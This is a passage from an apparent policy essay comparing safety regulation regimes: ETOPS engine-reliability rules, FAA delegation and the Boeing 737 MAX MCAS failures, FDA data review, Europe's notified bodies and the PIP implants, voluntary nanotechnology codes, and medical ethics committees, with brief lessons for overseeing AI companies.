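Regulators have sometimes replaced a calculation with service records. For decades, American airlines could not normally fly a twin-engine aircraft more than 60 minutes from an airport at its single-engine speed, which ruled out the most direct routes across oceans. As engines became more reliable, the FAA allowed 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, and longer diversions became generally available in 2007. Flights beyond the 60-minute limit are known as extended operations, or ETOPS.

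Each step depends on how often engines shut down in flight across the world fleet. Federal rules cap this rate, averaged over 12 months, and the cap falls as the permitted diversion time grows. The last column below is a rough estimate of how often an aircraft would lose both engines, assuming the engines fail independently and every diversion takes the full permitted time.

| Permitted diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Both engines lost, per billion flight hours |
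|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes, at first | 0.05 | 10 |
| 120 minutes, after required improvements | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1.1 |

For a 180-minute diversion, for example, the chance that either engine shuts down is 2 × 0.00002 per flight hour, and the chance that the other fails in the next three hours is 3 × 0.00002. Multiplying them gives 2.4 in a billion per flight hour. Permitted diversions have become much longer, but the estimated risk has stayed close to the one-in-a-billion target or moved towards it.

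Unlike that target, the shutdown rate is easy to check. At 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, a new fleet should have about five shutdowns in its first 250,000 engine-hours, so the FAA would soon notice a much higher rate. A maker can also get approval before its aircraft enters service by doing more testing, as Boeing did with the 777 in 1995. It must then report and fix problems during those first 250,000 engine-hours, and for longer if the shutdown rate is still too high.

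The estimate still depends on failures being independent. In 1983 mechanics serviced all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar and left out the same oil seals on each. All three engines lost their oil on a flight from Miami, and the crew landed only because they restarted one. Airlines flying twin-engine aircraft on extended routes must now keep one mechanic from doing the same work on both engines during a single maintenance visit, or have the work specially checked.

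### Air taxis in 2026

Electric air taxis take off vertically and fly on wings, so neither the aeroplane rules nor the helicopter rules fit them well. The FAA treats them as a special class and has written criteria for individual designs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. Under this limit, an air taxi with fewer than 100 catastrophic failure conditions would have a lower total allowed risk per hour than an airliner.

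Neither of the two leading American developers, Joby and Archer, had a type certificate by mid-November 2026. In the summer, Joby still expected commercial flights by the end of the year (Aviation Week, *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year-End*). *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (Ryan, 2026) reports that both now expect to carry their first American passengers in 2027. Joby plans to train FAA pilots and do more of its own flight testing in the first half of 2027, before the agency's pilots begin their certification flights. Archer had permission for piloted demonstration flights from runways in Los Angeles, but its aircraft had not yet switched from vertical to winged flight with a pilot on board.

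Slow review alone cannot explain the delay, because both companies still had to finish their own flight tests. The FAA is running a pilot programme that allows limited operations before full certification. Joby has flown demonstrations under the programme in Texas and Florida, but says commercial flights will depend on substantial progress in the FAA's flight tests. As with twin-engine aircraft, the agency is expanding what it permits as evidence comes in, though routine commercial service still requires a type certificate.

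### Machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C fits machine learning badly. A programmer can trace a line of ordinary code to a requirement, but not one of the millions of numbers in a neural network trained to recognise runways. The coverage tests also lose most of their value, because a network's code largely repeats the same few multiplications and additions. A handful of images might run every statement while showing almost nothing about how the network handles fog.

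In November 2025 EASA proposed its first general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation, and developers were demonstrating AI systems for cockpits and certification work. The FAA's 2024 roadmap favours starting with lower-risk uses and distinguishes models that are fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. In June 2026 the two agencies agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of their work on certification and flight-deck automation, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026).

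A neural network could be used sooner if it were paired with a simple conventional monitor that rejects dangerous outputs. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of those errors, a dangerous error gets through once in 10 million hours. That rate meets the target for hazardous failures but not for catastrophic ones. The calculation holds only if the two fail independently. If both rely on the same camera, glare that causes the network to make an error may also cause the monitor to miss it.

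## Who does the checking: delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Most of the people who check an American airliner against the FAA's requirements work for the company that builds it. Delegation means that a regulator lets the applicant's staff or a private body perform checks on its behalf. Aviation authorities around the world delegate because they have too few engineers to check everything themselves. The drawback is that they rely on people whose employer wants the certificate.

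### Why the FAA delegates

Boeing's engineers know more about a Boeing aircraft than any civil servant could, and there are far more of them. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, while the FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, for all of Boeing's airliner programmes. These figures come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

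Since 2005 the FAA has delegated mainly through the Organization Designation Authorization, which authorises a company to set up a unit of its own employees to act for the agency. These employees, called authorized representatives during the 737 MAX project, inspect parts, review tests and decide whether a piece of the design meets a requirement. Boeing pays its representatives, and it selected them with much less FAA involvement than under earlier arrangements.

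By law, the applicant must show that its design complies, and the FAA must find that it does. When an authorized representative makes that finding, Boeing employees do both jobs. The FAA still issues the type certificate, supervises the unit and can keep any finding for itself. It is supposed to keep the novel and safety-critical findings and delegate routine work. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

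This division of labour only works if the FAA knows which features are novel and dangerous, and it learns that mostly from the applicant.

### How MCAS passed review

In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737 to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The FAA reviewed the 737 MAX under the changed-product rule, as a variant of the 1967 design. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 on firm order, a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training.

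The new engines tended to push the nose up in some steep, high-speed turns. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In June 2013 Boeing employees decided together to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with this.

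Boeing then had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed that a pilot would recognise the problem in one second and respond within another three, a figure from FAA guidance for test pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees

which a pilot should be able to overcome. Boeing therefore rated a mistaken activation as "major" in ordinary flight and "hazardous" in more extreme manoeuvres. For the hazardous case, it multiplied the failure rate by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions. On that reckoning, MCAS could malfunction once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit of one in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that this is not a standard approach in the industry.

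MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. If Boeing had rated a mistaken activation as catastrophic, the ban on single failures with catastrophic effects would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

The technical review found no studies to support the four-second assumption, and Boeing had evidence against it. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation and called the result "catastrophic". At least four authorized representatives knew about the test. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing said it had not been required to share the documents that recorded the test.

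In March 2016, after flight tests showed poor handling near a stall, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It also raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The full movement took a little over nine seconds, less time than the test pilot had taken to react in 2012. MCAS could then activate again, and if the pilots only partly corrected each movement, the errors added up.

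Boeing did not properly redo the hazard assessment. Its engineers considered high speed the critical case and reasoned that several activations were no worse than one because pilots would correct each in turn. The safety assessment covered revision C of the software requirements, but Boeing added the low-speed function in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The chief project engineer, who had approved the change, later told the House committee that he had not known MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

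Hours after that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification work, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. It at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, but later delegated those too. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

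### The two crashes

In October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. On 29 October another crew took off in the same aircraft and countered more than 20 MCAS activations before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

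The FAA then told airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX just after take-off. The crew did cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, but at high speed they could not turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX.

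Indonesia's final accident report listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and the missing information in the manual, as well as a badly calibrated replacement sensor and poor maintenance records. Ethiopia's final report attributed the crash there to MCAS. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS was central, but objected that the Ethiopian report included too little about how the crew had flown the aircraft.

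### How far delegation was to blame

The House committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that its managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee replied that a compliant aircraft which crashed twice in five months was evidence of a broken system. Boeing said it had learned hard lessons and reorganised its safety work, and the FAA promised to work with the committee on improvements. In a settlement with prosecutors in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one charged.

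Other experts were less critical of delegation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review holds that more delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe, provided that the regulator stays engaged. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary defended the system in January 2020 and doubted that certifying the MAX as an entirely new type would have led to a stricter review. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in accidents while the regulator relied heavily on delegated checks.

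The FAA's engineers also probably would not have rejected the four-second assumption, since it came from the agency's own guidance. But they might well have objected to the single sensor if they had seen the whole design. In 2015 a Boeing representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and in 2016 another raised concerns about faulty readings and repeated activation. So the delegated checkers were competent enough to find the problem, but they raised it with colleagues, who dismissed it, instead of telling the FAA.

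### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including changes to them and any known ways they might fail. The agency may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. Since 2022 it has had to approve each new member of a delegated unit. A company may not stop its representatives from talking to FAA staff, and supervisors who interfere with a representative face fines. The law also protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

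The FAA itself made the decision on the redesigned MCAS. The new version compares both sensors, activates only once per event, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator.

The act also set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. The 737 MAX lacks one because the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that adding one would be impractical and expensive. Two later variants missed the deadline, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. The FAA has since certified one of them, the 737-10, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA certifies B737-10*.

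### Boeing's powers after the door-plug accident

In January 2024 a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, but nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place.

Delegation does not explain this failure, because the FAA took over the final airworthiness checks on every new 737 MAX in 2019 and its own inspectors had cleared the aircraft. By the time of a final check, cabin panels hide the place where the bolts should be, so a government inspection at that stage is a poor substitute for proper checks during assembly.

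The FAA responded by limiting production to 38 aircraft a month. It later raised the limit in steps to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. Their findings were similar, and in July 2026 the agency let Boeing certify all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, expects inspectors to use the time saved to find defects earlier in production.

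That is a sensible use of inspectors after the door-plug accident. The alternating weeks also gave the FAA a better basis for its decision than a promise from Boeing would have, though Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing the weeks. Other controls remain. In November 2026, Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

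All these powers concern individual finished aircraft. Boeing never lost its authority to make findings about designs, which is the kind of delegation at issue with MCAS. The FAA renewed that authority for three years in 2025.

### The FDA's own reviewers

The FDA delegates much less of its judgement. A drug company designs, runs and pays for its trials, but it must normally submit data on each patient as well as its conclusions. The agency's doctors and statisticians rerun the main analyses and try others that the company did not choose. FDA inspectors visit some of the hospitals to compare the data with patients' records. Companies pay their fees to the agency and cannot choose their reviewers.

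In 2010 an FDA reviewer went through individual case records from a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and found patients with apparent heart problems whom the company's count had left out. Outside researchers later re-examined the trial and largely confirmed the original result, so the reviewer's suspicion may have been wrong. But both sides could work from the records, which is impossible when a regulator sees only a summary.

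An agency needs a large expert staff to work this way. Even then, it can only analyse data that exist, so FDA reviewers cannot find a side effect that the trial never measured.

### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

Europe uses a third arrangement for medical devices. National authorities license private companies, called notified bodies, to decide whether riskier devices may go on sale. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and can try another if the first is too demanding.

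The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system and examined its design file, which specified medical-grade silicone. For most of the 2000s, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone instead. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then roughly 300,000 women around the world had the implants. A British review found that PIP's implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence of a significant long-term threat to health.

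PIP's founder went to prison for fraud. TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to audit paperwork and procedures, not to test implants. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to test devices or make surprise visits, but had to act on signs that a device might not comply. A French appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

Fraud is hard for any checker to detect, but the European system also had weaknesses unrelated to PIP's deceit. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a fictitious hip implant, modelled on a recalled metal-on-metal design, and found a notified body willing to approve it. European law now requires a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years, with tests on samples. The authorities also now supervise notified bodies more closely.

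| | FAA delegation during the MAX project | FDA drug review | Notified bodies at the time of PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the checker | The applicant | The government | A private company |
| Who chooses the checker | Mostly the applicant | The agency | The applicant |
| What the checker can see | The whole design, from inside | Data on individual patients | Documents, and the factory on announced visits |
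| Main weakness | Pressure from the employer | Cost, and dependence on the applicant's trials | Competition for customers |

### What independent checking needs

The best evidence on how to pay checkers comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and other economists ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates, when the true share was 59%. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most.

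Boeing's representatives had better access to the company than any outside auditor, but they could not easily reach the FAA. Under rules described in the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a representative with a concern first had to try to settle it inside Boeing's unit. Representatives could contact FAA engineers only on narrow technical questions, and had to submit a summary of the conversation afterwards. The 2020 act should remove that barrier if staff trust it.

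In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. An expert panel that Congress set up under the 2020 act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit to make retaliation harder, but managers could still affect representatives' pay and how likely they were to be laid off. Anyone who places evaluators inside an AI company must also decide who can sack them and whom they can call.

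The regulator supervising delegated checks also needs skilled staff. The FAA had two technical staff for each Boeing programme, some of them new to the work, and very few specialists in how pilots interact with machines. The Department of Transportation's inspector general warned in 2015 that the agency's oversight often found paperwork errors but missed problems that could bring down an aircraft.

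A regulator does not have to repeat every check to keep delegated checkers honest. Suppose that it redoes a random 5% of them. If a careless unit has wrongly approved 20 items, the chance that the regulator catches at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

But if the unit has made only one bad finding, the chance of catching it is 5%. Random rechecks can therefore expose habitual carelessness, but they will probably miss a single serious mistake like the one over MCAS. To catch such a mistake, the regulator has to review the most dangerous items itself, with engineers who can follow the whole analysis and are willing to question its assumptions.

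## Voluntary and ethics codes: the nanotechnology experiment

Boeing's representatives worked for the company seeking approval, but they checked its aircraft against legal requirements. Most nanotechnology firms had no such requirements to meet, because chemicals law treated their materials as existing products. Between about 2006 and 2010, governments and companies tried to manage the field with voluntary codes and reporting schemes instead. Regulators hoped the reporting schemes would give them the data they needed to write binding rules.

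### The European Commission's research code

In February 2008 the European Commission recommended a code for researchers, funders and governments. The Commission's *A code of conduct for responsible nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2009) sets out seven principles: meaning, sustainability, precaution, inclusiveness, excellence, innovation and accountability. The principle of "meaning" requires research to be comprehensible to the public and to serve people's well-being. Researchers should also remain accountable for the effects of their work on future generations, though the code does not specify to whom.

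The guidelines that follow are more concrete. Under them, funders should not support work that could violate fundamental rights, such as making artificial viruses that might cause disease. Researchers should also avoid deliberately putting nano-objects into the human body, food, toys or cosmetics until studies of long-term safety are available. Taken literally, this restriction would have stopped trials of nanoparticle medicines, some of which were already on the market. A binding rule would have needed an exception for these medicines.

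Under the code, funders should also ask for a risk assessment with every research proposal. The Commission could have enforced this through its own funding. It was the world's largest single funder of nanotechnology research, with €1.4 billion allocated to 550 projects, according to Harvard Law School's *European Commission Adopts Nanosciences Code of Conduct* (2008). But the code was voluntary, and in September 2008 national ministers only invited member states to "take note" of it.

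Britain's Technology Strategy Board, which funded industrial innovation, went a little further by attaching a modest condition to its funding. Applicants whose projects involved manufactured nanomaterials had to consider the risks to people and the environment (UK Government, 2009).

### The DuPont framework

In June 2007 the chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense published the Nano Risk Framework, a procedure for deciding whether and how to use a nanomaterial. It has six steps:

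| Step | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe | Sets out what the material is and how people will use it |
| 2. Profile | Collects data on its properties, hazards and likely exposure, from manufacture to disposal |
| 3. Evaluate | Estimates the risks and identifies missing data |
| 4. Manage | Compares ways to reduce the risks, such as ventilation, protective equipment or a change to the product |
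| 5. Decide | Chooses whether to go ahead, and records the reasons |
| 6. Review | Repeats the analysis when new evidence or a new use appears |

The most useful rule, in the third step, is that a firm without data on a hazard must either do the tests or assume a reasonable worst case. Missing data therefore counts against the product, as in drug approval, and the firm has a reason to pay for a test if it expects a good result.

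DuPont tried the framework on three materials and said it would use it for all its own nanomaterials. One was iron particles for cleaning polluted groundwater, which DuPont decided not to use at its own sites until it knew more about what happened to them after injection. A voluntary procedure can evidently change a company's decision if the company takes it seriously, although DuPont was not giving up an established product.

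A coalition of unions and environmental groups rejected the framework in April 2007, before the final version came out. They feared it would delay regulation and objected that a company and a single campaign group had written it. Environmental Defense replied that it wanted regulation as well.

### The Responsible Nano Code

The British code for businesses began in 2006 with the Royal Society, the fund manager Insight Investment and an industry association. Collinson, Alarcon and colleagues (2010), in *The Responsible NanoCode*, list BASF, Unilever, Tesco, the consumer group Which? and a trade union among the members of its working group. The code's seven principles cover board-level responsibility, consultation with those affected, workers' safety, risks to the public and the environment, wider social effects, work with business partners, and openness.

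Companies were to "comply or explain", meaning that a firm that did not follow a principle would say why in public. The same approach works reasonably well for company boards if shareholders read the explanations and can sell their shares or vote out the directors. The Nano Code contained much less that could be enforced. Its drafters did not intend it as an auditable standard. It set no levels of performance and gave no guidance on definitions or measurement, so a company could promise "thorough" risk assessments without specifying any tests.

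The organisers planned for an independent body to check companies against the principles from 2009, and for all nanotechnology businesses to be asked to sign up, according to 3BL Media's *Nanotechnology businesses agree ethical guidelines*. In the event, Cranfield University ran a pilot study based on interviews with a range of organisations. Collinson and colleagues, several of whom came from the bodies that had created the code, concede that the pilot was limited in scope but describe industry's acceptance as encouraging. Sutcliffe, another of the code's organisers, later said that the industry association had adopted the code but that there was no money to build an organisation to promote it.

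### What firms reported

The reporting schemes are easier to judge than the codes, because governments counted the replies. In September 2006 Britain's environment department, Defra, asked firms and universities to submit any data they held on their nanomaterials. It had consulted on the idea that spring and received 37 responses, 15 of them from industry (Defra, 2006).

Six submissions had arrived by April 2007, two of them from academics. *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007) reports that Defra expected more. A year later Bergeson put the total at nine, with none in the latest quarter. The final count was 13, and more industry bodies had commented on the scheme than took part in it.

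In the United States, EPA started a larger programme in January 2008. In the basic part, companies would report what they already knew, and in the in-depth part they would help pay for new tests. EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and its staff promoted the programme at over 30 meetings.

By December 2008, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). Large firms such as DuPont, BASF and Dow took part. Only four companies had joined the program's in-depth part, and all their materials were forms of carbon. EPA inferred that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

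The agency also compared the submissions with a database of suppliers and an inventory of consumer products, and estimated that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale had gone unreported. The estimate was rough because the lists included foreign suppliers and products covered by other laws, such as cosmetics, which inflated it, but missed products whose makers did not advertise them as nano, which lowered it.

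Coverage was somewhat better when counted by chemical instead of by material, because one chemical can come in dozens of nanoscale forms. EPA found 91 existing chemicals that firms were probably selling at the nanoscale. The submissions covered 28 of them, only 15 as commercial products and the other 13 for research.

Companies readily described their materials and uses, but very few sent the most important information, studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment. EPA could not tell whether participants had reported everything they made. DuPont's former partner, now called the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), had warned of this problem in advance, according to EDF's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety*.

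Firms had understandable reasons not to take part. Reporting took time, risked exposing trade secrets and gave a regulator information that it might use against the product. A company that found a hazard and reported it could lose customers to a rival that had never looked for one. EPA also used what it learned to identify several companies that owed it compulsory notices for carbon nanotubes and similar materials, which was good enforcement but gave firms little encouragement to volunteer.

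### The turn to compulsory reporting

The Royal Society explains in *S&T Committee (Lords): Nanotechnologies and food* that it had helped to found the voluntary code but also recommended compulsory reporting to Defra. In January 2010 a House of Lords committee proposed a confidential database of the food industry's nanotechnology research. *FSA gives thumbs up to nanotechnology database* (Food Manufacture, 2010) reports that the committee wanted participation to be mandatory because voluntary schemes had failed in Britain and elsewhere. Sutcliffe told 3BL Media that companies "could have headed off" this demand if they had run the earlier schemes sensibly.

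The British government resisted a compulsory scheme. In 2009 it promised to reconsider one if industry ignored a revised voluntary scheme. The following year it rejected a mandatory food database because it feared driving research out of the country, according to Soft Machines' *Nanotechnologies and food*. The House of Lords' *Nanotechnologies and Food* (2010) reports that a minister in the new coalition government repeated this argument in July and added that regulators would find it even harder to keep up if research moved abroad.

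American regulators moved slowly too. In 2010 GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that EPA finish a planned rule requiring notice of new uses of nanomaterials. EPA sent a draft to the White House budget office that November, but GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented. EPA did adopt a reporting rule, which took effect in 2017, more than eight years after the agency had published its own evidence that voluntary reporting was not enough.

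France was the first to require declarations. Since 2013, anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form has had to declare its identity, quantity and use. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that more than 930 organisations filed 3,409 declarations in the first round, covering about 500,000 tonnes. The number rose to 10,417 in 2014 and 14,584 in 2015, according to National Law Review's *French Ministry Publishes Report on Nanomaterial Registrations Received in 2015*.

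France had over 30 times as many participating organisations as EPA's basic programme, although its economy is much smaller. The number of organisations is a fair comparison, but the number of declarations is misleading because each firm in a supply chain files its own for the same material.

The register also showed that the largest volumes were familiar powders such as silica and carbon black, which strengthens tyres, rather than the new materials commonly associated with the industry, such as carbon nanotubes. This supported the pigment makers' argument that many nanomaterials are old products with a new label. It also meant that far more workers were handling nanoparticles than the voluntary schemes had indicated.

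Mandatory reporting did not guarantee good data. Firms described their substances so imprecisely in the first declarations that officials could say only that they covered between 243 and 422 different ones, the Food Packaging Forum reports. After some 52,000 reports, ANSES, the French agency that manages the register, found that it was invaluable for assessing risk but that reporting was still inadequate. The register was also mainly a census of materials, so a firm could comply fully without testing whether its material was toxic.

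Belgium and Denmark set up their own registers, but the European Commission decided against an EU-wide one and opted for a website that gathers existing information. The growth in French declarations may only reflect firms learning about the duty to declare, so it doesn't show whether the British worry about research moving abroad was justified.

### What the voluntary years produced

EPA called its programme a success in the same report that listed the gaps, with some justification. In less than a year it had learned which materials companies were developing, how they protected their workers and what information to request on a reporting form. If EPA had written a compulsory form in 2006, it would probably have requested some of the wrong information, since its experts still disagreed in 2007 about which properties of a particle firms should measure.

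The programme also contributed to international work. In 2006 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set up a working party on manufactured nanomaterials, which chose 14 common ones for testing. Governments and companies volunteered to sponsor them. Britain, for example, led the work on cerium oxide and zinc oxide with a £3.7 million project. Companies had reported 12 of the 14 to EPA, which suggests the basic programme had covered the most important materials even though it missed most of the others.

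The testing showed that many standard methods worked for nanomaterials but others needed changes. The OECD later revised its inhalation tests, and European chemicals law came to rely on such tests for the data it required on nanoforms. The International Organization for Standardization worked on a common vocabulary and in 2011 issued a guide to evaluating nanomaterial risks that drew heavily on the DuPont framework. The organisers of the Responsible Nano Code later turned it into general principles that, according to *The Responsible Nano Code*, have figured in discussions of synthetic biology, robotics and AI.

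The voluntary period therefore gave regulators the shared methods and language that a binding rule needs, but companies gave them very little new evidence about hazards. Governments paid for much of the testing, and they could have done so without asking firms to sign anything.

### From Nuremberg to ethics committees

Medical research has had ethics codes for much longer, and they too began without legal force. In August 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted 16 of 23 doctors and officials accused of crimes that included deadly experiments on prisoners. The judgment listed ten conditions for experiments on people, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". Others require that animal experiments come first, that the risks be in proportion to the importance of the problem, and that the subject be free to stop at any time.

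No government made the code law at the time, and many American doctors thought it did not apply to them. Germany had already issued guidelines in 1931 that required consent to experiments, but they did not restrain the doctors later tried at Nuremberg.

The World Medical Association adopted its own code, the Declaration of Helsinki, in 1964. Doctors wrote it for doctors, and it was more flexible about consent when the research might also treat the patient. In 1966, almost 20 years after Nuremberg, Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, described 22 American studies he considered unethical. In one, researchers had injected live cancer cells into elderly hospital patients without telling them what the cells were. Respectable institutions had run these studies, and journals had published many of the results.

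The situation changed when researchers began to need ethical approval for other reasons. The 1962 drug amendments required consent from people taking experimental drugs, unless doctors thought getting it was not feasible or not in the patient's interests. In 1966 the US Public Health Service made review by a local committee a condition of its research grants. Federal funders did the same for genetic engineering with the safety guidelines that followed the 1975 Asilomar conference.

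The grant rule did not cover research by the Public Health Service's own staff, who did not need its grants. Since 1932 the service had been observing about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, even after penicillin became the standard cure. The study ended only after a journalist exposed it in 1972. In 1974 Congress passed a law requiring ethics committees at institutions that received federal money for research on people.

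Publication and drug approval added pressure. The 1975 version of the Declaration of Helsinki called for independent committees to review research plans and said journals should not accept reports of research that broke its principles. In 1981 the FDA issued full rules on consent and ethics committees for the trials it regulates, whoever pays for them. The agency may reject data from a company that ignores these rules.

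The threat is credible because regulators have carried it out. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University after inhaling a chemical that the FDA had not approved for that use. Federal officials suspended nearly all the university's federally funded research on people for several days. The suspension stopped the work of hundreds of researchers who had nothing to do with the study, and gave every other university a strong reason to examine its own committees.

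### When a code binds

A simple condition captures the difference between these cases. A firm that cares only about money will comply with a code if

c < p × L

where c is the cost of complying, L is what the firm loses if somebody finds that it has not complied, and p is the chance of that happening. Suppose that a toxicity study costs $200,000 and that a firm would lose $1 million in sales if customers learned that it had skipped the study. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected loss is $50,000, and the firm skips the study. If a regulator will not allow those same sales until it has seen the study, p is close to 1 and the firm pays for it.

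The same amount is at stake in both cases. When a firm has only published a promise, such as a nanotechnology code or an AI safety framework, outsiders usually have to discover any breach, whereas a firm that needs a grant or an approval has to provide the evidence.

Clinical trial registration offers a good test of this idea. Since 1997 American law had required researchers to list trials for serious diseases in a public register, but many did not. Then a group of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing unregistered trials, with a deadline in September 2005. The journals had no legal power, but researchers needed to publish. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials in the main American register rose 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714.

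In clinical trials, however, a voluntary rule that made compliance a condition of going ahead worked better than a law that wasn't enforced. The law, passed in 2007, requires many trials to post their results within a year of finishing, with fines of more than $10,000 a day for failing to do so. When researchers at Oxford checked 4,209 trials that were due, only 41% had reported on time, and the FDA had not yet fined anyone.

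Evidence from the chemical industry also supports the idea. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, the industry's main American trade association created a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care and required its members to adopt it. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members had improved their environmental performance more slowly than other firms. At that time the association did not expel members for poor performance, so a firm could benefit from the code's reputation without improving.

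Ethics rules are also weaker where nobody needs approval. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether this changed the emotional tone of their own posts. The company relied on its general terms of use for consent. It had no federal grant and was not testing a drug, so American rules did not require it to ask an ethics committee first. The journal that published the study in 2014 later added an expression of concern, long after the experiment had ended.

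The condition is too cynical to describe everyone's behaviour. DuPont held back its iron particles without outside pressure, and many doctors asked for consent before anyone required it. But firms like DuPont, which already had toxicologists and a reputation to protect, were the most likely to join a voluntary scheme, and a regulator mostly needs information from the firms that are less likely to join.

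Requiring approval also creates a demand for easy approval. In 2009 undercover congressional investigators invented a surgical gel and asked commercial ethics boards, which charge for their reviews, to approve a trial of it. Two boards rejected the study as too risky, but a third, Coast, approved it. A real company would have needed only one approval to go ahead, and could have chosen among boards much as a device maker chooses among Europe's notified bodies.

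## After release: monitoring, conditions and withdrawal

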